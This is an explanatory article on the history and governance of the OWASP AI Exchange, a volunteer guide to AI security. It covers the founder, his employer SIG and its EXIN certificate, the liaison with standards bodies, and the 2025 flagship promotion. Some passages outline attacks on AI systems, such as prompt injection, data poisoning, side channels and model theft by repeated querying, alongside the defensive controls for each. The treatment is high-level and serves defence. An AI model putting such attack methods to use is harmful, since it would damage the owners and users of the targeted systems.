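# The OWASP AI Exchange: its origins, its founder and its rise to flagship status

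## OWASP and what the AI Exchange publishes

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to the security and privacy of AI systems. It describes the attacks that an AI system may face and matches each one with controls (measures that prevent, detect or limit a threat). Volunteers write it as a project of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free tools and guidance on software security. The project started in 2022 under another name and has since become one of OWASP's flagship projects.

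### The Foundation, the Board and the project leaders

OWASP started in December 2001 and has been a United States non-profit since April 2004. By its own count, it has more than 275 active projects, which volunteers create and maintain, and more than 250 local chapters. Many programmers know it for the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical security risks in web applications.

The Foundation has a small staff, with seven people listed on OWASP's *Staff* page. Andrew van der Stock, the Executive Director, is responsible for administration and programmes. Starr Brown, the Director of Open Source Projects and Programs, looks after the volunteers' projects and finds them resources and funding. The seven-member Global Board sits above the staff and sets the Foundation's strategy, policies and annual budget. According to OWASP's *Global Board* page, OWASP's members elect the Board's members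 for two-year terms, and the Board generally meets in public once a month. OWASP's *June 2026 Videoconference* (2026) lists all seven members as present at the meeting of 24 June 2026, with van der Stock and Brown as guests.

A new project needs the Foundation's approval, after which its leaders run it with a good deal of freedom within the rules of OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021). Each project must have between two and five leaders, who must be OWASP members, though contributors need not be. A leader is the main point of contact, keeps the project's page up to date, tries to publish at least one release a year and makes sure the project follows OWASP's policies. A leader cannot sign a contract with a company, because a project is not a legal entity and has no bank account. Such agreements go to the Foundation. The Project Committee, the staff and ultimately the Board oversee the projects,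 and any of them can act against a leader who breaks the rules.

Under the policy, project leaders also hold their posts as individuals, and their employers have no claim to the role. This applies to Rob van der Veer, the AI Exchange's founder and lead editor, who is Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group (SIG), a software assurance company in Amsterdam. The project's other two leaders are Aruneesh Salhotra, who handles promotion, collaboration and fundraising, and Behnaz Karimi, who handles training and red teaming (testing a system by attacking it).

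### One guide in eight parts

The Exchange is a single publication spread over several web pages, and its editors update it continuously rather than in yearly editions. Every page has an edit link to its source text on GitHub, a site for collaborating on files. As of October 2026, OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* divides the guide as follows.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0. Overview | The essentials, summary tables of threats and controls, and a method of risk analysis |
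| 1. General controls | Governance, limits on sensitive data, limits on the damage a misbehaving model can do |
| 2. Input threats | Attacks through ordinary use of the model, such as prompt injection (crafted instructions that manipulate its behaviour) |
| 3. Development-time threats | Attacks on the engineering environment and on suppliers, such as data poisoning (tampering with the training data) |
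| 4. Runtime conventional security threats | Break-ins to the running system, such as theft of what users type in |
| 5. Testing | Simulated attacks that expose weaknesses |
| 6. Privacy | Protection of personal data, and people's rights over it |
| 7. References | Further reading and training material |

Some of this goes well beyond hacking. The first entry in OWASP's *1. General controls* is an "AI program", which means that an organisation knows what AI it has and takes responsibility for it. The editors concede that one could call this out of scope for cybersecurity, but they keep it because an organisation can hardly secure AI that it doesn't know it is running.

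The editors use "all AI" to include large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), linear regressions, sets of hand-written rules and lookup tables built from statistics. Most of the text is about machine learning, though, and systems of hand-written rules get a short list of the threats that also apply to them. The editors didn't organise the guide around chatbots because they think the threats to generative AI largely overlap with those to older kinds, with some risks much higher, some lower and only a few entirely new.

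OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter*, the project's statement of purpose, limits the Exchange to "the security OF AI", meaning threats against AI systems. This excludes the use of a chatbot to write malware. It also excludes the theft of the customer database behind a chatbot, since ordinary security manuals already cover databases. The Exchange covers the assets that AI adds, such as training data, models and prompts, and its editors tell readers to treat it as an extension of their existing security programme.

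Van der Veer (2024), in *AI and OWASP*, a slide deck dated 12 December, put the AI Exchange guide at 170 pages. A PDF generated from the website on 21 April 2026, OWASP's *AI Exchange* (2026), has 321 pages. The home page, OWASP's *AI Exchange*, listed 383 pages in May 2026 and still did on 10 November.

On those numbers the guide more than doubled in under two years, but they are rough, because the page count of a web text depends on how somebody lays it out. In an undated earlier PDF, OWASP advertised "over 200 pages", but the table of contents in the same file stops at page 141. The 62 extra pages between April and May 2026 could be new writing, since the project had planned a major update before the summer, or they could come from a different layout. Someone probably updates the figure of 383 by hand from time to time, since the count on the home page did not change between August and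 October 2026, even though the editors rewrote the mission statement in OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* during that period. The page counts are good enough to show that the guide has grown a lot, but not to calculate a growth rate.

### Three ways to steal a model

An example shows how the guide is arranged. A trained model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training has adjusted until the model does its task. Training can be very expensive, so a competitor may want a copy of the model. An attacker may also want a copy because they can try out attacks on it for as long as they like, with no usage limits and nobody watching.

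The guide covers model theft in three entries, each in a different part. OWASP explained in an early version that the editors sort threats by attack surface (how and where the attack takes place) rather than by the resulting harm. They do this to link every threat to its controls, which depend on where the attack takes place.

In a "direct runtime model leak", an attacker breaks into the servers where the model is running and reads its parameters from memory or storage. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* also uses the term for side-channel attacks, in which someone infers details of the model from its response times, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Most of the controls, such as access control and encryption, would protect any valuable file. More specialised ones include a trusted execution environment (a sealed-off area of the hardware in which the model runs),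 random delays that blur the timing signal, and obfuscation, which means storing the model in a deliberately confusing form.

The model's parameters are also stored in the development environment, where an insider can take them, as can an outsider who gets into a code repository or finds badly protected storage. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* calls this "direct development-time model leak". Defences include screening staff, checking suppliers, encrypting stored data and keeping the model in a separate area that only people who need it can enter. Confidential computing can go further by hiding the parameters even from the engineers working with the model.

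In the remaining case, the attacker never touches the file. They send the model many inputs, collect the outputs and train a new model on the pairs until it behaves like the original. OWASP's *2. Input threats* calls this "model exfiltration". Encrypting the parameters doesn't help, because the attacker uses the model just as a customer would. It can help to limit the number of queries, restrict who may send them, and watch for series of inputs that cover the possibilities too methodically. But *2. Input threats* says that exfiltration is typically hard to prevent if attackers have access and the model allows intensive use, and that a suspicious pattern may come from a harmless heavy user.

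Either kind of break-in can give the attacker an exact copy of the model, whereas querying yields an imitation. The editors consider an imitation good enough mainly for preparing evasion attacks, in which crafted data push a model into a wrong decision, and usually too crude for other purposes. The difference also affects watermarking, a control that the entries share, in which the owner hides a secret marker in the model to recognise a stolen copy later. Watermarking works better on an exact copy than on an imitation, because the attacker is unlikely to have collected the inputs that would reveal a typical watermark.

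So the split is useful, though it causes some repetition (the two break-in entries describe the harm in the same words) and is inconvenient for a reader who only wants to know how to keep a model from being stolen. For that reader, OWASP provides a summary table, the AI security matrix, which is sorted first by what is at stake and groups the three thefts under the confidentiality of the model. The scheme has also been stable. Van der Veer's diagram of December 2024 has the same three thefts in the same three places, under slightly different names.

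Few organisations need to read all of this, and the overview includes questions for narrowing it down. For model theft, the questions are whether you train or fine-tune the model yourself and, if so, whether it is intellectual property or a likely target for evasion. A travel agency that rents a chatbot from a large provider can answer no and skip model theft, but it still has to consider prompt injection and where its customers' messages end up.

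### The GenAI Security Project and AISVS

OWASP has other AI projects with names that are easy to confuse. The GenAI Security Project, also a flagship, covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. It grew out of the Top 10 for LLM applications, which applies the formula of the original Top 10 to language models and lists prompt injection first in its 2026 edition. The project now publishes many separate documents, including *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, on systems whose models take actions as well as answer questions, and a twelve-part playbook on data security. OWASP also offers a Top 10 for these agentic applications and criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor.

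AISVS, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, is a checklist that developers and auditors use to verify an application against technical requirements at one of three levels of strictness. On the Exchange's site, OWASP recommends the LLM Top 10 for a quick sense of the main dangers of language models, the Exchange for working out which threats apply and what to do about them, and AISVS for assessing a finished application.

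That account comes from the Exchange's own team and flatters the Exchange by calling it coherent and other resources fragmented. The factual part is accurate. The GenAI project's catalogue is a collection of documents, and a top ten is incomplete by design. The LLM Top 10, for instance, has no entry for the leaking of users' prompts, which the Exchange covers. But the subjects overlap more than the account suggests. Both projects cover agentic AI, and the Exchange's section on it refers readers to the GenAI project for the details. The projects differ in form, since the Exchange is one text and the GenAI project publishes many, and in breadth, since the GenAI project has no reason to cover fraud detectors or credit-scoring formulas.

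### Driving standards without setting one

AISVS matters less to the Exchange than the standards written by international and European bodies. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, publish international standards negotiated by committees of experts. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe, where their joint committee JTC 21 writes the standards that support the EU AI Act. The Act states broad duties, and the standards detail how a company can meet them. Three documents recur in the Exchange's history: ISO/IEC 27090 on AI security, ISO/IEC 27091 on AI privacy, and prEN 18282, the draft European standard on cybersecurity for the AI Act.

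The charter says the Exchange aims "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". It is undated, but its to-do list runs from release 0.9 to release 1.0, which suggests an early text. The charter warns that too many overlapping guidelines would confuse people and so leave AI systems open to attack. Its remedy was to write one overview with a common vocabulary and supply it to the committees drafting the official standards, which the Exchange does through a formal liaison. The committees decide what to include, and companies that want to comply with a standard follow the committees' document.

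OWASP has since made stronger claims. In its Impact Report for 2025, it wrote that it had "effectively set the standard for AI security, through the AI Exchange". The overview page makes a similar claim but adds the word "informally". This doesn't seem to contradict the charter, which appears to use "standard" in a different sense. ISO/IEC and CEN/CENELEC still issue the formal standards, and OWASP still contributes text to them. An informal standard is whatever most practitioners use, so whether the Exchange has become one depends on how many of them use it. The overview page has endorsements from security staff at Dutch Railways, Peloton and Lenovo, which show that some people at large companies value the guide, but not that the profession as a whole relies on it.

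## From the 2022 guide to the AI Exchange

According to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, Rob van der Veer founded the AI Exchange in 2022. The same history has the project starting as the AI Security and Privacy Guide "on October 22" and taking the name AI Exchange a year later. The date is almost certainly a slip for October 2022, since an earlier OWASP PDF of the text has "in October 22". Whether "founded in 2022" is right depends on whether the guide and the Exchange are one project, and the people involved have described that differently over the years.

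### Van der Veer's work in AI and security

Van der Veer has worked in AI since 1992. In a speaker biography for its 2024 Lisbon conference, OWASP lists him as an engineer, researcher and chief executive in AI businesses. At SIG he set up its practices for AI and for security and privacy, and he was a senior director there when the guide came out.

He was also leading the group that wrote ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard on the life cycle of AI systems, published in December 2023. It builds on ISO/IEC 12207, an older standard for ordinary software, and covers what changes when the software is AI. Van der Veer (2024) gave examples in *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*, a slide deck dated 19 February. Engineers work with real data, so the development environment needs more protection than usual. Someone has to notice when a model goes stale. When a company retires a system, it has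 to consider destroying the data as well. He argued for the standard on the grounds that data scientists tend to build AI in a lab, without test code or documentation and with little thought for security, and he cited SIG's own benchmark as evidence.

This work is based on the idea that AI needs the same discipline as other software. In *AI is just software* (2024), his opening keynote in Lisbon, van der Veer said that clients who ask how to make AI reliable and secure should "keep calm", because they already know about testing, training and documentation. But he then told the audience to panic, because people have a poor record of making good software.

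By early 2023, van der Veer's work also included two other OWASP projects. SAMM, the Software Assurance Maturity Model, lets an organisation measure how well it builds secure software, and he wrote its guidance for agile teams. OpenCRE is a catalogue that links the requirements of different security standards, so a reader of one standard can find the matching passages in the others. The Exchange has a similar aim for AI.

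People around the project also use the word "founder" loosely when describing van der Veer's role in OpenCRE. OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us* calls him the founder of OpenCRE. A later OWASP conference biography calls him a co-founder, and he told the Lisbon audience that he had created it "with a great team".

### The AI Security and Privacy Guide

Four months after the guide was started, van der Veer introduced it on the Application Security Podcast, in an episode that OWASP AI Exchange lists under 23 February 2023. He and the hosts discussed how AI engineering differs from ordinary software engineering, the mistakes AI engineers typically make, the threats that come with AI and what teams can do about them. These topics suggest that the guide was a practical text for people who build AI systems, and that attacks were only one of its subjects.

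Eight days earlier he had given a talk at OWASP's conference in Dublin, "Attacking And Protecting Artificial Intelligence". He later described the talk as a structured walk through the theory of AI security, and he reused one of its slides in Lisbon. The slide shows the training pictures for a model that seemed to tell huskies from wolves perfectly. When the engineers checked which parts of the pictures the model relied on, they found it was using the background. All the wolves stood in snow, so the model had learned to recognise snow, which made it useless for its purpose even though nobody had attacked it.

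Van der Veer's slides of February 2024 credit the guide with a list of privacy controls, though the list may have changed since October 2022. Some are ordinary security measures that also protect personal data, such as storing less of it or limiting the effects of unwanted model behavior. Others concern people's rights. Under these, a company should check that it may reuse personal data for a new purpose, ask for consent, look for unwanted bias, explain what the system does, keep the data accurate, and let people see, correct or erase their data or object to its use. Encryption can't meet these requirements, which is presumably why the guide had "privacy" in its title as well as "security".

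### The launch in October 2023

The Exchange came out of van der Veer's work on European standards. In 2023 he was in the CEN/CENELEC working group writing the security requirements for the EU AI Act, and he told the Lisbon conference that he had noticed the group needed more expertise. By then he had built up the guide with a number of experts. He wanted to call publicly for more and set up an initiative, the AI Exchange, where they could discuss AI security openly.

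SIG announced the Exchange in a press release on 24 October 2023. According to Software Improvement Group (2023), the OWASP Foundation had introduced the Exchange "with the lead of" van der Veer, and experts could contribute through a GitHub repository at owaspai.org. The release didn't mention the guide, so anyone who read only the release would have thought that OWASP had started something new. The website now calls the same event a rebranding.

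The Foundation also promoted the Exchange in an open letter published before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The letter urged governments to agree on practical security standards for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* quotes the letter's warning that without alignment there would be "a Babel of standards". In the letter, the Foundation asked summit attendees to join the AI Exchange, which OWASP wanted to make the place where people writing different standards agreed on a common approach.

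That is good evidence that the Exchange had the Foundation's backing from the start and wasn't just van der Veer's side project, but weaker evidence that anyone in government took notice. John Sotiropoulos, a core contributor to OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, explained the Foundation's position to the magazine. He reported good feedback from individuals, including some at cybersecurity agencies, but the governments hadn't responded when the article appeared. When asked which standards OWASP was promoting, he named the LLM Top 10 first.

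An early version of the Exchange's page is much less polished than the letter. OWASP asked for contributions to the AI Act's security standard "towards mid-December" and added that help was urgently needed. Contributors were working in a GitHub repository and a Word document at the same time. They had a to-do list with the most urgent jobs at the top, and a separate list for people with access to ISO/IEC documents. The page matches the Exchange's controls to guidelines that British and American agencies published in late November 2023, so this version probably dates from the last few weeks before the deadline.

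According to the page, OWASP maintained the Exchange "as part of the OWASP AI guide project" and planned to publish material from it in the guide from time to time, with credit to the contributors. The page referred readers to the guide's privacy part for the rights of individuals, such as consent and access to data. The guide was meant to be the publication, with the Exchange used to draft material for it. Instead, the Exchange became the publication, and privacy became one of its chapters.

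### From working title to project name

This took more than a year. In October 2023 the address owaspai.org led to the GitHub repository, and the project later moved the text to its own website, which had better navigation. OWASP left a notice on the old page for readers whose browsers still took them there. The notice is undated, but the move had probably happened by June 2024, when van der Veer gave his Lisbon audience a link to a single entry at owaspai.org.

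The name was slower to change, and van der Veer used it inconsistently. In his slides of February 2024, he called the Exchange an OWASP project "since Q4 2022", which treats it as the guide under a new name. A few slides later, he credited the privacy controls to the guide, as if it were a separate work. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, an email to OWASP's Board on 29 May, van der Veer (2024) called the AI Exchange the "working title" of his guide project. In his keynote a month later, he described the guide as the official project and the Exchange as something established under it. He signed an email to the Board that July as leader of the "AI security and privacy guide - including the AI Exchange".

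By 12 December 2024, van der Veer no longer mentioned the guide in the introduction to his slides, which listed his OWASP work as SAMM, the AI Exchange and OpenCRE. The GitHub repository still has the guide's name.

"Rebranded a year later" refers to when the new name appeared. In the founder's emails to the Board, the guide was still the official project for at least eight months after that. So a reference to the guide in a document from 2024 may well mean the Exchange.

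### Who started it

On the early page, OWASP wrote that the initiative for the Exchange "was taken by OWASP, triggered by Rob van der Veer". The website now says that van der Veer founded it. These accounts seem to conflict over whether OWASP or van der Veer started the Exchange.

Most of the conflict disappears when the guide and the Exchange are treated separately. The early page describes the Exchange, the call for experts in autumn 2023, while the present history covers the whole project, including the year when it was only a guide. Van der Veer could have started the guide in 2022 and prompted OWASP to launch the Exchange a year later. He said more or less this in Lisbon, where he also thanked his co-leaders, including Sotiropoulos and Sandy Dunn.

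The accounts still differ over credit. Van der Veer says that he had the idea for the Exchange and set it up, whereas "triggered" suggests a smaller role. But even the early page names nobody else as the source of the idea, and it is hard to see what OWASP's "initiative" would have involved beyond lending its name and platforms. Anything van der Veer launched as a project leader was formally OWASP's anyway. Putting the organisation first also made practical sense in late 2023, because OWASP was using the page to ask strangers to contribute to a common effort.

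It therefore seems fair to call van der Veer the founder, though nearly all the testimony comes from him, his employer and the project. The founding year is less exact, because he started the project in 2022 and set up the Exchange within it in 2023.

### What SIG gave the project

Software Improvement Group (SIG) employed the founder, van der Veer, and publicised the launch. Its launch announcement on a press portal, *Advancing AI Security Together*, lists him as the company's press contact but gives an OWASP email address for him in the text, so he was speaking for both organisations.

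SIG also gave the project its starting material, an existing threat model for AI. A threat model is a structured account of how someone might attack a system. The OWASP Foundation says in the press release that the Exchange was using SIG's framework, and *Connect with us* describes SIG's contribution as "the initial framework of AI threats and controls". Infosecurity Magazine illustrated its article on the open letter with a SIG diagram taken from the Exchange.

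It is harder to say how much of today's text comes from SIG. Van der Veer's slides from February 2024 show the Exchange's framework as a diagram of an AI system, with threats where people use the model, where engineers develop it and where it runs. The Exchange still has one part for each of these. The diagram is probably based on SIG's threat model, and if so, SIG supplied the publication's basic structure. Volunteers have since added a great deal to it.

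The project calls itself an "independent space", and several facts support this. Under OWASP's rules, van der Veer leads it as an individual. OWASP AI Exchange credits 83 people from 25 countries with shaping the text, and lists the two other leaders under different companies, Aruneesh Salhotra under Zenjin AI and Behnaz Karimi under Accenture. SIG also can't keep the text for its own exclusive use, since its competitors may copy all of it without asking.

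But a list of contributors doesn't show who decides what goes into the Exchange. The lead editor is a senior executive at SIG, which donated the framework and advises clients on the same subject. Calling the Exchange "independent" is accurate in the sense that SIG doesn't own or formally control it, but would be misleading if it implied that the Exchange had developed separately from SIG.

### EXIN and the certificate

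SIG's interest became more concrete in 2026 through EXIN, an exam institute that certifies IT professionals and began in 1984 as an initiative of the Dutch economics ministry. SIG announced on 1 July 2021 that it had bought EXIN (Software Improvement Group, 2021), and EXIN's *Boosting Careers for 40 Years* describes the institute as "proudly part of SIG".

On 3 September 2026 EXIN launched a certificate called AI Security Professional, "based on the OWASP AI Exchange". According to the preparation guide (EXIN, 2026), candidates answer 40 multiple-choice questions in 90 minutes and need 26 correct answers to pass. The Exchange is the only required reading, and every exam topic refers to one or more of its chapters. Because an exam needs a fixed text, EXIN hosts the OWASP AI Exchange PDF of 21 April 2026. Candidates can download it for free but pay for the exam.

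According to EXIN's *Your AI systems will be assessed. Can your team prove they’re qualified?*, van der Veer designed the courseware and helped develop the exam. EXIN also uses his work on standards as a selling point. In a table comparing its certificate with three competitors, EXIN's *The AI security certification the market will ask for* backs the claim of alignment with the AI Act by citing the "co-editor of the Act's security standard".

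EXIN has described who made the certificate in two ways that are hard to reconcile. *Who in your organization is qualified to secure your AI?* (2026), EXIN's press release for the launch, states that OWASP doesn't endorse certification providers and that EXIN developed the certificate independently, with OWASP's awareness. On the certificate's page, EXIN calls it "jointly developed with SIG". Both can be true if "independently" means without the OWASP Foundation, but it can't mean without SIG or the Exchange's lead editor. The press release has a paragraph about SIG but doesn't mention that SIG owns EXIN.

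None of this is evidence that SIG has changed the Exchange to suit an exam. Any other institute could build a certificate on the same free text, and van der Veer reasonably argues that the knowledge was already open to everyone but people had no way to demonstrate that they understood it. Still, a company in the SIG group now earns money from exams on a text that SIG's Chief AI Officer edits, so SIG has a financial interest in the Exchange's growing reputation. The project could easily tell its readers this. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* lists the certificate in its table of training material, alongside paid courses from the SANS Institute and ISC2, and names EXIN as the provider without mentioning SIG.

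## How the project became an OWASP flagship

The AI Exchange became an OWASP flagship project in March 2025, a title few OWASP projects have. In the programme for its June 2026 conference in Vienna, OWASP (2026) introduced the guide as "OWASP's flagship project". OWASP currently defines the title in terms of strategy, not the quality of the text. A month before the promotion, the Exchange was still at the lowest of OWASP's maturity levels.

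### What the title means

"Flagship" used to be a grade that OWASP gave its projects. In a blog post, OWASP (2014) sorted them into Incubator, Labs and Flagship. Incubator projects were experiments, and Labs projects had produced something valuable that might not be ready for production. Flagships were "production quality projects that organizations can trust and depend on". OWASP admitted in the same post that some flagships had become inactive and perhaps no longer deserved the label.

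The top maturity level in OWASP's *Project Handbook*, an undated draft, is Production, which means a project is highly reliable and well documented. An Incubator project is still being designed and its ideas are unproven, while a Lab project is reliable for most uses but lacks polish. Flagship status marks a project's strategic importance to OWASP's mission and is "NOT a maturity level". The Project Committee recommends Flagship candidates to the Board.

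In principle, then, a project can become a flagship at any level of maturity. OWASP's binding Project Policy, adopted in 2021, mentions neither flagships nor maturity levels. It refers leaders to the handbook for details, with a placeholder where the link should be. However, a newer OWASP community site lists "Flagship project criteria" directly after the Incubator and Lab stages, much as OWASP did in 2014. OWASP's own pages therefore give some support to the view that a flagship is a project that has passed the hardest tests.

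### A seat at CEN/CENELEC

The argument for calling the Exchange strategic was its work on official standards. OWASP isn't a standards organisation, so it needed a way into the committees, and at first van der Veer provided it. He represented the Netherlands in JTC 21's AI Act security group, Working Group 5, which also works with ISO on ISO/IEC 27090. In his May 2024 email, he told the Board that OWASP's involvement had until then "depended completely" on him, and that some people at CEN/CENELEC had asked about OWASP's status and hadn't always taken its role seriously.

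In January 2024, OWASP applied to become a liaison organisation, an outside body that a standards committee formally admits to its work. The European member countries voted on the application and approved it after six weeks. OWASP could now read a working group's documents, contribute text and join its meetings for about 700 dollars a year per group. Van der Veer expected the committee to treat the material as official input rather than as something that "Rob and his team" had prepared. He could also bring colleagues along or send them in his place.

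In his slides of February 2024, van der Veer listed CEN/CENELEC and ISO's 27090 group among the project's "active liaisons". The vote had only just finished by then, or was still under way, so he was probably using the term loosely. In May he wrote that everything was in place, but the paperwork continued into July, when he was still waiting for CEN/CENELEC to confirm that it had received OWASP's signature.

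OWASP relied on van der Veer almost as much after the project became a flagship. By December 2024, he was OWASP's liaison officer to CEN/CENELEC as well as co-editor of the AI Act's security standard. When the Board decided in July 2024 that OWASP needed a project to coordinate its links with standards bodies, though, he asked to stay out of it so that he could concentrate on AI security, and he recruited two other people for it.

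The leader of the project supplying text to the standard is therefore also one of the standard's editors. He is well placed to know what the committee accepted, but he is not a neutral source.

### How much of the standards came from the Exchange

In the same December slides, van der Veer reported a "78 pages contribution" to ISO/IEC 27090 and wrote that CEN/CENELEC had adopted content "verbatim". In 2026, the project's website lists contributions of 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and another 70 to prEN 18282, the draft standard for the AI Act. All these figures come from the founder or his project, and neither has explained why the ISO/IEC 27090 figure changed from 78 to 70.

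The page figures probably count what OWASP submitted, because they are too high to describe what ended up in the standards. The draft of ISO/IEC 27090 that went on sale in April 2025 has 46 pages in total (ISO/IEC, 2025). The bibliography of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) starts on page 55. Layout explains some of the difference, but the committees must also have condensed or dropped much of the material. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an outside commentary, the published standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each.

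The "verbatim" claim is harder to check because the slide doesn't identify the passages. The claim also refers to an early text. Van der Veer told the Board in February 2025 that the working group had approved the AI Act standard and that a consultation of the European Commission and the EU countries had begun on 7 February. CEN-CENELEC published its public draft fifteen months later, so there was plenty of time to rewrite the text.

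The draft's structure differs from the Exchange's. For each main type of attack, the committee lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it, whereas the Exchange sorts threats by where the attack takes place. The committee also uses a single definition of model theft, covering both direct access and repeated querying, while the Exchange has three separate entries. Some of the Exchange's sentences may have survived in the draft, but the committee didn't adopt the guide as a whole.

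Neither standards body seems to have confirmed the figures publicly. The foreword of prEN 18282 names Working Group 5 and its secretariat but doesn't list contributors. OWASP's text could have reached prEN 18282 indirectly, because its definitions of data poisoning and model theft cite ISO's draft of 27090, to which the project says it also contributed. ISO27001security doesn't mention OWASP in its account of ISO/IEC 27090. None of this counts for much against the project, because standards committees rarely say who wrote which paragraph.

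A few features of the standards fit van der Veer's account. ISO/IEC 27090 draws on ISO/IEC 5338, the life-cycle standard whose writing he led. Like the Exchange, it covers attacks on AI systems but not attacks that use AI. An annex to prEN 18282 recommends ordinary good software engineering for AI development, as he has long done. Other experts hold these views too, so the resemblance is weak evidence by itself. Together with the liaison and his post as co-editor, it makes a substantial contribution likely, though the estimate of its size is still the project's own. OWASP's home page gives no page count and says only that the Exchange "shaped" both standards, a claim that is easier to defend.

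ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, four years after work on it began, while prEN 18282 is still a draft, with a warning on its cover that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. CEN-CENELEC sent prEN 18282 to its members for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the scheduled date. DIN (2026), the German standards body, accepted public comments until 15 July, and OWASP AI Exchange credits volunteers with reviewing the standard that summer. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish it on 12 January 2027. Companies will get the main legal benefit, a presumption that they meet the matching requirements of the AI Act, only once the EU also cites the published standard in its Official Journal.

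### The request of February 2025

The promotion to flagship status began at a good moment for the project. On 16 February 2025, in the email *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) reported to the Board on both standards and proposed a publicity campaign for March. Its message would be that OWASP "leads the way in pragmatic AI standards and guidelines", because its practitioners keep standards from being "made in an ivory tower". Four of the seven Board members replied, all in favour.

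The Board met on 25 February. The agenda in OWASP's *February 2025 Videoconference* (2025) gave van der Veer fifteen minutes to discuss standardisation and listed no motion about flagships. On the same day Steve Springett, the Board's vice chair, wrote to the Project Committee in *Flagship status for two AI projects* (2025), asking it to review two projects and recommend them to the Board if they met the criteria. The two were the Top 10 for LLM applications, which he listed as a Lab project, and the Exchange, which he listed as an Incubator project under its old name, AI Security and Privacy Guide.

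Starr Brown, who directs OWASP's projects, answered the next morning that the committee would add the Exchange to its reviews. She promised to share the "standardization / legislative reasons" why the project would soon attract attention. Scott Clinton, a leader of the LLM project, argued for his own project by citing five new sponsors in a month, a community of more than 10,000 people growing by 38% a quarter, and over a thousand downloads a day. Nobody in the thread offered such figures for the Exchange, and the case for it was based on the standards.

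The committee met on 26 February and decided that the question was outside its authority. Björn Kimminich reported the next day that the flagship title was separate from the maturity levels and didn't need the committee's endorsement. He said only the Board could award it, because the decision could involve "strategic or political factors" that the committee had no insight into.

Springett replied that he had come to the committee because he was following its charter. He quoted the sentence that makes the Project Committee responsible for evaluating requests for flagship status and bringing a recommendation to the Board. If the committee lacked the insight to do this, he wrote, someone should remove the sentence from the charter. He said he would bring a motion for both projects himself.

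Springett was right about the text. The draft handbook has the same procedure as the charter, and a committee can't drop a duty from its charter by saying that it no longer applies. Kimminich also had a point, because OWASP's committee rules reserve strategy for the Board, and the committee's members were experts on projects. But as a result, the people best placed to judge the Exchange's maturity passed the request on without assessing it.

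### The missing vote

The next regular Board meeting was on 25 March 2025, but OWASP's *March 2025 Videoconference* (2025) has only a blank agenda template for it, with the placeholder "Motion to TBA". OWASP's *Board Summary* (2025), a set of 56 staff slides for March, has a section by Brown on projects, which covers old code repositories, shared accounts and monthly town halls but doesn't mention the promotion. No public minutes of a vote have turned up, so it isn't known who voted for the motion or what reasons they gave. The Board may have voted electronically between meetings, since the template has a heading for such votes.

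Two days after the scheduled meeting, OWASP (2025) announced that the LLM project had become the GenAI Security Project and a flagship. The press release was about that project's new name and didn't mention the Exchange. The Exchange's promotion has no comparable public announcement, so its date comes from weaker sources. Bhagyashree, on the blog of the security vendor Akto, dates both projects' promotions to March 2025. This fits the emails, and nothing contradicts it.

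### A flagship from the Incubator

In the GenAI announcement, Andrew van der Stock, OWASP's Executive Director, called promotion to flagship status rare and "a very high bar for any project". He said a project must be "mature, active, and strategic" to OWASP's core mission, and the Board must confirm the promotion by vote after a thorough evaluation. Although he was praising the GenAI project, he presented these conditions as applying to all projects.

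The Exchange easily met two of the criteria for flagship status. It was active, with 65 experts by van der Veer's count in December 2024. It was also clearly strategic, since it had helped get OWASP onto the committee writing a security standard for a major law.

Maturity is the difficult criterion, because on 25 February the Exchange was still at the Incubator level, which the handbook calls an "experimental playground". The label may have been out of date. The handbook requires project leaders to apply for each step up, and van der Veer's team may never have done so. Standards committees were already working with the text, so it was probably more mature than the label suggests. And if the handbook's definition is the right one, the level didn't matter, because the Board was deciding what was important to OWASP and was entitled to put standards first.

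But van der Stock said publicly that maturity did matter, and there is no sign that anyone at OWASP assessed the Exchange's maturity. The committee didn't evaluate the project. Much of what the Board knew about the standards work came from van der Veer. If the Board made its own assessment in March, it hasn't published it. The GenAI project was only one step higher than the Exchange, at Lab, so neither of the new flagships had reached Production when Springett asked for the review.

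The flagship title is therefore good evidence that OWASP's leadership considered the Exchange important in early 2025, but poor evidence that the guide is accurate or complete. A security team deciding whether to rely on the guide would learn more by reading a chapter on a threat it already understands.

### After the promotion

Several outside organisations have since worked more closely with OWASP on AI security, but none of the people involved has credited the flagship title for this. The first case was under way before the announcement. On 21 March 2025, in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, van der Veer (2025) told the Board that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry alliance, had unanimously agreed to offer OWASP a seat on its Technical Steering Committee. The invitation was to OWASP as a whole, which would be the committee's first non-sponsor member. The Board had picked Springett as its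 delegate for the matter at its previous meeting. Van der Veer suggested that Clinton join the talks along with himself and Aruneesh Salhotra.

A year later the Exchange was having trouble getting routine help from the Foundation. On 28 March 2026, van der Veer (2026) asked the Board in *Need signing contact* for someone to sign a venue contract. The project was organising a policy forum in the Washington area with its own sponsors' money and was about to lose the room. Van der Stock had been unreachable. Van der Veer described "a pattern of slow turnaround" and mentioned a request about a sponsor that had been open for 45 days.

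Springett, who by then chaired the Board, explained that the Foundation had recently lost two employees and that the Board had no authority to sign contracts. Van der Stock then offered his "heartfelt apologies". He had searched his inbox for the contract without finding it, and he asked the project to log such requests as tickets, which all the staff can see. Van der Veer had thought the ticket system was only for invoices. He accepted the apology but wrote that the team had felt "a little bit left alone".

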